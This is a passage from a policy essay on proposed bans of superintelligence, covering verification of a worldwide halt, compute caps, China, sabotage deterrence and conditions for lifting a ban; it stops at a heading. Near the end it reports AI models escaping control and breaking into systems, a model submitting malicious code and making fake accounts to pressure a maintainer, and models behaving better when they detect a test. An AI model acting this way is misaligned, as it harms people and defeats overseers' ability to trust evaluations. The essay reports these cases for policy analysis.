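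### What the ban advocates' own words imply

Yudkowsky and MIRI base their position on odds, since both allow that people might one day build superintelligence safely. By comparing AI's risks with what a nuclear regulator would tolerate, MIRI sets a limit on acceptable danger that large benefits alone could not override. This limit is stricter than the break-even calculation but much less strict than requiring certainty.

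Taken literally, PauseAI's demand for a guarantee of safety allows no risk, although campaigners may use "guarantee" in the everyday sense of a strong assurance. PauseAI also demands democratic control, and that demand would still apply even if superintelligence were very likely to be safe.

StopAI comes closest to absolutism, because any risk estimate above zero would fail its demand for proof. Its members might relax the rule if only superintelligence could stop an approaching asteroid, but their proposal does not cover such a case.

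The *Statement on Superintelligence* rests on both odds and principle. Its requirement of scientific consensus on safety is about the odds, and its requirement of public support is about consent, which people can give as well as refuse.

Sanders and Casar would write a permanent ban into law, but their reasons sound conditional. In a statement from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders says that he wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control" and that people throughout the world must determine the future. Neither reason would support a ban if people could control such a system and had voted to build it.

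Public statements are weak evidence of what would change anyone's mind, because campaigners write them to persuade. Researchers could learn more by surveying supporters of a ban, asking whether they would still want it if the chance of extinction were 10%, 1% or 0.01%, and then asking again on the assumption that superintelligence would bring a cure for ageing. People who are weighing odds should stop supporting the ban once the risk is low enough, and should accept a higher risk if they would get the cure. People who hold the ban as a sacred value should give the same answer throughout, and the offer of a cure might make them angry.

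## Whether a worldwide halt could be verified and enforced without war

A worldwide ban on superintelligence would protect nobody if one country could keep training in secret. Governments that stopped would want to check that their rivals had stopped too, and they would need a way to deal with a country that cheated or never joined.

### What an inspector could see

AI chips are the easiest thing to track because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories in the world do the central step in making the chips. Inspectors could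 count new chips as they left those factories and follow them to registered data centres. If that failed, governments could halt production.

Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million with no known owner. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and only 15% of the chips have been traced to a particular data centre using public sources, although that search covered only large sites.

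Large data centres are easy to spot, but smaller ones are harder to detect. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

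The table shows what a hidden site of each size could do, on MIRI's assumption that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 months |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 160 years |

Satellites could help prevent a secret training run at the scale of today's frontier models, but they could not enforce MIRI's cap on training compute, because a site too small for them to recognise could exceed it in under two weeks. The cap leaves some margin for error, since a single secret run just above it would, with today's methods, produce a model weaker than many already in use. Still, only chip tracking and human informants could enforce so low a limit.

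A government could also hide a large site. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), a country could put 100,000 chips on the seabed, but large training runs need a lot of hands-on repair, which is extremely difficult underwater. Technicians could reach chips in a disused mine much more easily. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they expect the largest to be hard to hide.

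A secret project also needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. Governments could begin these soon because none needs new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, since a small and loyal team may keep its secret.

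### What stays hidden

MIRI's treaty would leave most chips running existing models, so inspectors would need to know what each chip was doing as well as where it was. Baker and colleagues' other three methods address this. Security features inside the chips could log their work, separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure things such as power use. Inspectors could then repeat a sample of the declared work on a computer both sides trust and compare the results. Much of this technology does not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around these methods until research has advanced considerably.

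In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider one crude method of preventing large training runs promising. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, because that sends little text out of a group. Training a large model across many groups would be prevented, because the groups would need to exchange huge numbers of updates over the slow connections. The method needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read anyone's code.

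The method works only as long as large training runs need fast connections. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing techniques for training across distant sites. If these techniques improve enough, a government could break the cap with many small clusters, each legal. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, lowering the permitted cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But a competent government might disguise the traffic, and a lower size limit would subject more innocent owners to inspection.

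Research ideas are even harder to detect, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for inspectors to interview. An unfamiliar method in an approved training run would also be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Scher nevertheless called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

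AI that can do research makes a halt harder to verify. Interviews with human researchers would reveal little if a model had done the work. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it. Barnett notes that the files of the largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. If a halt began after companies had trained a model that could automate AI research, it would therefore have to control what small clusters were running.

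### Why the cap has to fall

Suppose better methods reduce the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three a year. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP must then fall to 10²⁴/3ᵗ after *t* years to keep limiting AI to the same capability. After four years that is 10²⁴/81, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

The factor of three is based on a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's 60-fold figure is higher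 still, but averaging the same data another way gives 16-fold.

The last column of the table assumes that one top gaming graphics card performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Cap after four years (FLOP) | Time until the cap reaches 10²² | Time until one gaming card could reach the cap in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 × 10²² | 6.6 years | 10 years |
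| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10²² | 4.2 years | 6.4 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁰ | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 60-fold | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

A single card has too little memory to train a large model well, so the last column is a warning sign, not a forecast. Still, even at the threefold rate, a run the size of GPT-3's, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, would be legal under inspection at first and illegal about a year later. The limit on unregistered clusters would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to one after two and a half years, and to roughly one gaming card about two years after that. Universities, film studios and eventually gamers would have to register their machines. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

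Annual reviews of the cap might not be enough. The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft with the same starting cap, would require members to review the cap at least once a year. At Epoch AI's tenfold annual rate, a cap reviewed yearly would be ten times too high by the time of each review.

Some evidence suggests that small training runs gain efficiency more slowly than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains came from a few inventions that help large runs far more. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have cut the computation needed by only a factor of 20, compared with thousands at the frontier. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, however, so the frontier figures are extrapolations. If the pattern held under a ban, the cap on training computation could be lowered more slowly.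 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests it might not hold. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected ever more computing power, and under a lasting limit they would look for methods that suit small ones. By contrast, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the computation needed for modest levels of ability had fallen by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covered.

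All these rates apply to a world where research is unrestricted. A research ban like MIRI's could slow the fall. How long a compute cap can last before it has to cover ordinary computers therefore depends mostly on the research ban, which is the part of the treaty that inspectors are least able to check.

### Whether China would carry on

Opponents of a halt often say that China would continue. How quickly China would overtake a country that stopped depends on how far behind it is. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models from all countries have trailed the best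 closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

Other measures suggest a smaller gap. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. This is compatible with Epoch AI's figure, because a small difference in scores can still represent months of work. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had matched a closed American model within 93 days but still trailed the best ones.

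The gap is wider in some dangerous skills. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers judged an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, significantly weaker than the leading models at cyberattacks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models.

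If the United States stopped alone, China might take longer to catch up than the number of months it is now behind. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap, because 81% of its progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and once the leader stops there is less and less to copy. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute just 1.12 million of the world's frontier chips to China, which favours the longer estimate. Either way, the American lead would be gone within about a year, far sooner than MIRI expects anyone to solve alignment.

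The objection is therefore strong against a halt in one country, such as the domestic ban in the Sanders and Casar bill. A worldwide halt would also bind China, so the question is whether China would agree to one and whether the United States would ask it to.

Chinese leaders have spoken more warmly of international rules than American leaders have. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But neither offered to stop training, and China's 2017 national plan aims for world leadership in AI by 2030. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control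 over AI. Trump took the same position at the UN a year later.

Talks between the United States and China have produced only narrow agreements. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The hotline for AI incidents followed in 2026. The two governments can agree on particular dangers, but neither step limits how powerful a model anyone may train. On present evidence, the US government's refusal is at least as large an obstacle to a halt as China's.

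### Bombing reactors and bombing data centres

Yudkowsky's precedent for bombing a forbidden data centre is Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before Iraq had started it up. Many people long regarded the raid as a model of successful prevention.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources and interviewed scientists from the programme, reached a more mixed verdict in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She concluded that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material and that Iraq had no firm weapons programme when Israel struck. The attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start a secret one. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, but ten years later the country was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

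Israel's second raid looks more successful. On 6 September 2007 it destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar, with North Korean help, according to American intelligence. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria to avoid retaliating. Syria cleared the site, denied that it had been a reactor and is not known to have tried to build another. The civil war that began in 2011 makes it hard to say how much the raid had to do with that.

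A government that lost a data centre could respond as Iraq did, by spreading its remaining chips among sites too small for satellites to recognise. Chips are much easier to move than a reactor. If the company had already copied the finished model elsewhere, the strike would come too late. Unlike Israel, the attackers could use their control of the few factories that make the chips to stop the country from replacing what it lost. A new gigawatt data centre would also take about two years to build, based on Epoch AI's figures.

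Military force can also cause inspectors to lose access. Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

Unlike Iraq and Syria, the countries most able to build superintelligence have nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb, but they decided against it, and China tested its first weapon in October 1964. Nuclear powers have sometimes suffered conventional attacks without responding with nuclear weapons. India struck Pakistani air bases in May 2025, and Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers a few weeks later. But those attacks left each victim's nuclear deterrent largely intact. A government convinced that superintelligence would determine who rules the world might regard the loss of its main data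 centres as a much worse defeat.

Airstrikes are a more believable threat against a small country outside a treaty than against the United States or China. Those two countries would have to stay in the treaty because they preferred it to racing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, described a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying, then corrupt a training run through a cyberattack, and bomb the data centre only if milder methods failed. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying.

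Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this standoff already partly exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. To make it more stable, they want governments to state clearly how they would escalate and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. MAIM would deter only projects that a rival found threatening enough to attack, not AI development in general.

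Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that superintelligence deterrence has an observability problem, meaning that states may not be able to tell when to act. A state might miss a rival's breakthrough in methods that needed no new buildings, or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and start a needless conflict. A government can retaliate after nuclear missiles have landed, but it would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeded. Leaders would therefore have to act on a guess, and the pressure to act early would grow as research sped up. Defenders can answer that deterrence has never required certainty, and that even a moderate chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars should make a government cautious.

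The sabotage may also be less mutual than the name suggests. If the leading country's models are far better at breaking into computers, as the tests of Kimi K3 indicate, they may also be better at defending them. The country behind would then have less hope of stopping its rival by cyberattack and more reason to consider missiles. MIRI's treaty also lets members sabotage a forbidden project, but everyone would know in advance which projects were forbidden, and inspectors would have a chance to settle doubts first.

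### What arms control shows

States have given up whole classes of weapons without going to war over them. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and in July 2023 its inspectors confirmed that members had destroyed the last of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. Any member may also demand a surprise inspection of another, a right that MIRI copied into its treaty, but none has ever done so. Syria, however, joined in 2013 under threat of American airstrikes. It surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept or remade enough sarin for an attack that UN investigators blamed on its government in 2017.

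The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the programme's extent only after a leading scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. One informant can expose an enormous violation, but in this case that took more than a decade. The example suggests that a ban on AI research would be hard to verify, because its enforcers would also have to find people doing forbidden work in ordinary-looking laboratories.

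Nuclear treaties are the most encouraging precedent. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. The United States and the Soviet Union also let each other's inspectors into military sites and, under the START treaty of 1991, each phased out more than four thousand warheads. Taiwan, which cannot join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepts inspections through a separate arrangement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests a similar arrangement for inspecting the island's chip factories.

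Even a simple numerical limit can be hard to verify. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Seismographs in other countries can detect such explosions, but the two governments disagreed over how accurately they measured them, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. An AI training run produces no tremor that foreign instruments could record. Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the computation needed to reach a given AI capability also shrinks threefold every year.

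Scher lists other ways the comparison fails. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop AI and earn money from it. The features that make AI dangerous also make it useful, and most people do not yet see it the way they see nerve gas. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but the market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion. Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. These figures measure different things, but the AI industry has far more to lose.

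Inspections can also expose secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance often threatens a country's security. AI inspectors might learn how a rival's best models work, or what its military uses them for. Baker and colleagues hope to reduce this problem with equipment that confirms claims about a chip's computations without revealing the computations themselves, but engineers have yet to build much of it.

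Countries may have less reason to cheat on a superintelligence ban than on a nuclear arms treaty. A country that secretly builds nuclear weapons gains power over its rivals, but on MIRI's view, one that secretly builds a misaligned superintelligence would destroy itself as well. A government that believed this would have reason to obey the treaty even if it could cheat undetected. If a government instead expected to keep control of the system, it would have strong reason to cheat, and inspectors would have to find even small sites in time. Verification therefore matters most where leaders dispute the danger, and those leaders are also the least likely to let inspectors in.

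## What would have to be shown before a ban was lifted

Inspectors can enforce a ban, but someone else has to decide what evidence would be enough to lift it and who may accept that evidence. Most ban advocates have written far less about these questions than about what to forbid.

### The conditions side by side

| Proposal | What must be shown | Who judges | Could anyone meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
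| Yudkowsky in TIME | No test given | Nobody named | Only in words |
| MIRI's agreement of November 2025 | Nothing in the articles; a commentary suggests several conditions | The United States and China, jointly | Perhaps, after years or decades |
| PauseAI | A guarantee of safety, and democratic control | An international agency | Not if "guarantee" is literal |
| StopAI | Nothing would be enough | Nobody | No |
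| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | Nobody named | Yes, if somebody defines the terms |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Nothing; it is permanent | A later Congress could repeal it | Only by changing the law |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | A fully staffed department with clear rules | Not clear; presumably the department | Yes, within a few years |

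Only the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill has a condition that officials could plainly meet, but meeting it would not settle whether AI is safe. The department would then have to decide that case by case, using rules that nobody has written yet.

Yudkowsky thinks developers get only one try, so evidence about a system would have to come before anyone builds it. He ended *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* by saying that people are not ready and not on track to become much readier, but the article does not specify what a government would have to achieve to be ready.

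In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues at MIRI suggest four conditions for lifting a ban: a record of solving alignment problems over several years, an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project that the whole world can monitor. They add that leaders might want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and the risk of war first. Those are reasonable worries, but every added condition makes the ban harder to end, because researchers might solve alignment while unemployment stayed as contentious as it is now.

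PauseAI wants independent testers to check models for dangerous abilities before anyone deploys them, but it warns that such tests are not enough on their own, so a good result would not provide the guarantee it demands. StopAI needs no condition for lifting a ban because it believes no experiment could ever show a superintelligence to be safe.

### What would count as a scientific consensus

Climate science shows how to measure agreement among experts. John Cook and colleagues (2013) read the abstracts of nearly 12,000 papers. About two thirds took no position on whether humans were warming the planet, and 97% of the rest agreed that they were. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change instead appoints authors to assess the evidence, and governments then approve the summary line by line.

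Counting papers would be a poor way to measure scientific consensus on superintelligence, because AI researchers would be making a forecast about a system nobody had built, whereas climate scientists were agreeing about something they had already measured. A standing panel or a survey would work better, but the result would depend heavily on the question asked.

In the 2023 survey that MIRI cites, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%, and about 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Most researchers therefore already agreed in 2023 if "safely" means only that disaster is less likely than not. But the median estimate was far higher than a risk of 0.002% a year, the level the Existential Risk Observatory took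 from nuclear reactors. A condition for lifting a ban therefore needs a number for the acceptable risk at least as much as one for the share of experts who must agree.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published another survey in March 2025, with 475 respondents, most of them academics. About 70% opposed halting research aimed at AGI until there was a way to fully control such systems. This suggests that many of the people who would judge whether to lift the prohibition proposed in the *Statement on Superintelligence* don't want one. But about three quarters thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, so some may have opposed a halt because they thought the danger was remote. Both surveys predate the AI agents of 2026, and opinions may have changed considerably since. The interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence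 Explosions* are more recent, but they found the field divided.

It is also hard to say who counts as an expert. Employees of the leading companies know the most about frontier models, but many own shares that would rise in value if the ban ended. Many alignment researchers, who have studied the problem longest, chose the field because they were already worried about it. Most authors at AI conferences belong to neither group and have never trained a frontier model. Drug regulators generally stop advisers from voting on a product in which they have a financial interest. A strict version of that rule for AI would exclude most of the people who know how the systems were made.

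Some voting rules would let a minority keep a ban in place forever. If 100 experts vote and lifting the ban requires 95% agreement, ten who think, as StopAI does, that nobody can control a superintelligence can block it for as long as they hold their seats. A two-thirds rule would take away their veto, but governments could then lift the ban while 33 of the 100 experts were predicting extinction. "Broad" consensus sounds closer to two thirds than to 95%, though the signatories never gave a figure. Agreeing in advance on which experimental results would count would help, because dissenters would then have to dispute the results rather than simply withhold consent.

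### What would count as public buy-in

Governments could measure public support with polls, referendums or votes in parliament. Polls are the easiest method and the least reliable. The 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll included both people who would wait for proof of safety and people who would never accept superintelligence. New evidence would probably win over only the first group, and the second could prevent "strong" buy-in only if it were large.

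Governments would also have to choose which public must agree, since the statement doesn't specify one. If every country had to consent, a single government could block superintelligence permanently, while a worldwide majority could overrule whole countries. In *Pause World*, Elmore imagines a body like the United Nations providing democratic oversight, and argues that even a treaty between the United States and China would represent more of the world's people than the present arrangement does. That is true, since a few companies decide now, but only about a fifth of the world's people live in those two countries, and most of them cannot vote their government out.

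Public support can also fade. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, and thirty years later their parliament voted to allow new reactors on existing sites. Either decision could be reversed, though not easily. If the fears about superintelligence are right, the public could do nothing if it changed its mind after someone had built it, so a narrow majority in a single vote would be a poor basis for lifting the ban. A safer rule would require majority support in several votes held some years apart.

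### Two moratoria in biology

Biologists have twice halted promising work because of its possible dangers. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. The moratorium was voluntary, and researchers appear to have kept to it.

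The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if precautions matched the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed ordinary laboratory care. Riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and the participants advised against doing the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into binding guidelines for the research it funded. Its scientists then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the result was far less infectious than the virus itself. Such findings helped persuade the agency to relax the rules from 1979, and by 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

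The public had little say at Asilomar but more in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976. The council appointed a panel of residents, including a nurse and a former mayor, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in early 1977. This is probably the best precedent for public buy-in, because non-experts heard the evidence and had a real decision to make.

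The *Statement on Superintelligence* has almost the same structure as an earlier statement on heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use such editing to create a child until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

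Nobody had the job of judging whether either condition had been met. In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict rules. It asked for continuing public participation, whereas the summit had asked for consensus. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Prominent scientists called for a formal moratorium on heritable editing in 2019. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited it, a few with exceptions, and in 2023 the organisers of a third summit said it remained unacceptable.

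Biologists lifted one moratorium within a year, while the conditions for the other remain unmet more than a decade later. This is partly because the scientists at Asilomar faced a practical question about containment that they could answer with experiments on bacteria in a sealed room. They also kept weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. The 2015 organisers asked for agreement from the whole of society on a moral question, which no experiment can produce.

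Neither case is very close to AI. The researchers at Asilomar were deciding whether to resume their own work, as AI companies would like to do, and their optimism turned out to be right. But they could begin with the least dangerous experiments and learn from them, whereas ban advocates think the lessons from weak AI may not carry over to strong AI. Genome editing shows that a loosely worded norm can restrain nearly everyone for years. The norm failed once, when He Jiankui edited human embryos, and the known consequences were three edited children, the third born in 2019. MIRI thinks that if even one developer broke a ban and built superintelligence, everyone would die.

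### The dispute over MIRI's exit plan

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for a ten-year slowdown. In an online discussion of the November agreement, its supporters complained that MIRI had planned how to stop AI development but not how to restart it.

Opponents of a halt mainly object that alignment researchers need money, computing power, talented colleagues, and more capable AI to study and use as assistants, as well as time. A halt would give them time but reduce much of the rest. MIRI's proposed ban on research would make this worse, because the same discovery can make a model both safer and more capable, and officials may be unable to permit safety research without also permitting capabilities research.

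Plan A's supporters also doubt that a halt would last. In their war games, with people acting as governments, this kind of agreement often broke down. If a treaty is likely to collapse after 15 years, its members should do as much safety research as possible before then. Critics add that the November paper blurs the difference between saying alignment will take decades and saying it might. If alignment could be solved sooner, work that sped it up would be very valuable.

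Defenders of the treaty answer that it does provide a way to lift the ban, because its governing body can change the rules. That body can approve work once researchers produce credible safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a particular system is safe to build and use. The defenders say that anything more detailed would be guesswork, and they would rather leave the decision to people who will know more. In the meantime, a safety team that needed more computing power could apply for it, and independent researchers could check that the request was justified. The defenders also say that MIRI plainly wants people to build superintelligence eventually.

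One supporter of Plan A replied that if the governing body starts approving AI development, the world is back in Plan A. That seems right, and it narrows the disagreement to what evidence the body should accept. Plan A's supporters would accept a safety case based on control, which means monitoring and restricting an AI enough that it could do no serious harm even if it tried. They would then use controlled systems to help with alignment. Scher and colleagues doubt that people could safely get useful work out of AI they could not trust.

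The legal texts support the critics on some points. Both versions provide for a review conference every three years, where members could reconsider the ban, but set no standard for doing so. Under the draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, one country could keep the main prohibition in place forever by objecting to an amendment. That draft also relies on voluntary contributions to fund the alignment research on which the case for lifting the ban depends.

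Plan A sets out a more definite research programme and gives a date, 2040, for building superintelligence. But the date is part of a story, and Plan A's supporters also say that development should go further only when there are credible safety cases. Whoever judged those cases would be under pressure from governments that had waited ten years. If alignment research failed, the supporters would turn to enhancing human intelligence, in the hope that smarter people could solve the problem. Many of MIRI's sympathisers favour that too. Plan A therefore offers a better way to produce evidence, but neither side has said how much evidence would be enough.

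A ban could also end for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might suspect that a secret project is close to superintelligence, and have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build their own. The conditions for lifting the ban would matter little at that point.

### How near the safety condition is

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) reports that AI agents working as researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. This is encouraging progress toward automating alignment research, and work on models this small could probably continue under MIRI's compute limits.

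The agents also relied on a score that let them try a method, measure the failure again and keep whatever worked. Nobody has such a score for the most important question, how a system much smarter than its testers would behave once it could escape correction. A method that reduces deception on a test may have removed the deception, or it may only have taught the model to avoid the kind the test detects.

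When research has no score, someone has to judge whether it is any good, and AI is still bad at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimated figure for humans was 77%, which suggests that experts themselves are some way from a consensus about which approaches are promising. Automated researchers would produce far more proposals than people could read, so models' poor judgment could limit how much time automation saves.

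Serious misconduct also continued. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders noted in September that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and broken into other companies' systems, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its own breach. In a July test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards, so the test shows what the model was inclined to do without those safeguards, not how it behaves for ordinary customers.

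In follow-up experiments reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the same model often labelled such an attack harmful. A safety case that relied on a model's stated values would therefore have missed the problem.

Nobody could soon meet MIRI's suggested standard of a record lasting years. If "years" meant five and the count began with the August 2026 results, the earliest anyone could meet it would be August 2031, and a serious failure before then would presumably restart the count. Someone willing to accept control instead of alignment might be satisfied sooner, but would first have to explain why a company that missed a breach for two weeks could contain a more capable system.

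Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute repeated its test, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore occur only when the models detect a test, and a body deciding whether to lift a ban would need a way to distinguish it from improvement that also holds in real use.

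## Which partial measures ban advocates have accepted and refused

No government has adopted a ban, so ban advocates often have to decide how to respond to partial measures, such as a reporting law, a company's pledge or a halt to new data centers. In 2023 Yudkowsky said a six-month pause would be better than none but refused to sign the letter calling for it. Others have since endorsed steps they consider inadequate, and advocates have rarely opposed a partial measure outright.

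### Building the means to halt later

A government can register chips, train inspectors and give an agency the power to close data centres, but wait to stop AI development until it sees a reason to. MIRI supports these preparations because its proposed halt would need them, but it advises governments not to settle for them. The power to close data centres protects no one until it is used, and by the time leaders wanted to use it, their economies and armies might depend on the systems they would have to switch off.

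MIRI has more reason to value these preparations than rules about today's products. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told the Clearer Thinking podcast that most of the biggest AI companies have publicly said they are trying to build superintelligence, and that chatbots are only a step towards it. A law about what chatbots may tell their users wouldn't stop companies from pursuing that goal, whereas a chip register would help enforce a ban. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for some of the same tools, but didn't ask anyone to use them yet.

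### Three state bills

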